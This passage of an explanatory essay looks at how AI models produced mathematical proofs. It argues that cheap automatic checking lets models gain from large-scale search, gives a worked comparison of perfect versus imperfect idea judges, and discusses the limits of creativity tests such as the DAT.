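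Both cases fit Huang and colleagues' description of models' output as mainly combinational, meaning that it joins familiar ideas in new ways. But much human mathematics combines familiar ideas too, and Sauer remarks that mathematicians are known for reusing a few tricks.

At least one proof took a less familiar route. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a procedure could decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The natural approach was to find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof avoids that step. Zhang and colleagues had found that older models were worse than people at recognising that sort of change of perspective in picture puzzles.

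Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says that all 372 papers contain "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to find new applications for these ideas once they understand them. A proof that people can't follow still settles the question, but it gives them less to build on.

### Why a checkable goal makes a difference

According to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), mathematics differs from most other research because a computer can check a candidate proof or program at almost no cost. A system can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

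The size of this advantage depends on how well the system can recognise a good idea. Suppose that the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve, and that a judge picks the best one from a list. If the judge's scores correlate with true quality at *r*, the expected quality of the chosen idea, in standard deviations above the model's average, is:

quality of the chosen idea = *r* × expected quality of the best idea on the list

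The table compares a perfect check (*r* = 1) with a judge at *r* = 0.35, the highest correlation Bao and colleagues found for AI judges of research ideas.

| Ideas generated | Chosen by a perfect check | Chosen by a judge with *r* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Choosing from a thousand ideas with the weaker judge gives a worse result than choosing from ten with a perfect check. The AI judges may track true quality somewhat better than 0.35 suggests, because individual scientists' ratings are also noisy. Still, the example shows why generating more ideas helps much less in an open brainstorm, where there is no way to confirm that an idea is good, than in mathematics.

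Large-scale search does not fully explain the proofs, however. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, so they could not have come from a swarm of 10,000 agents like the one the company had used for an earlier result. The search consisted partly of trying many problems. A model that fails on nine problems in ten can still produce hundreds of results if it is given 4,000 problems and the successes are easy to confirm. The same success rate would be less useful for ideas at work, where someone would have to find out which one in ten was good.

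Who asks the question may matter as well. Mathematicians had already chosen the problems and agreed on what would count as a solution. The agents in Ahmad and Schmidgall's society got only a topic and did worst at deciding what was worth finding out. In Bao and colleagues' study, where the scientists had supplied the puzzle, reasoning models proposed hypotheses as varied as the authors' own. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking models to propose new mathematical conjectures and having mathematicians judge, blind, whether they are interesting. The proofs would still be easy to check, but the choice of question would not.

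The results in mathematics also make it harder to infer a gap in creative achievement from a gap on word tests. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues based their reassurance to creative professionals on the DAT. But the DAT doesn't measure the ability to pursue a goal, notice that an approach has failed or combine two techniques over 60 pages, and any of these could matter more to a proof than the distance in meaning between "violin" and "tomato". No published study seems to have given the DAT or the AUT to the models that produced the proofs. Even if those models scored below the most creative tenth of people, they would still have solved problems that nobody in that tenth had solved.
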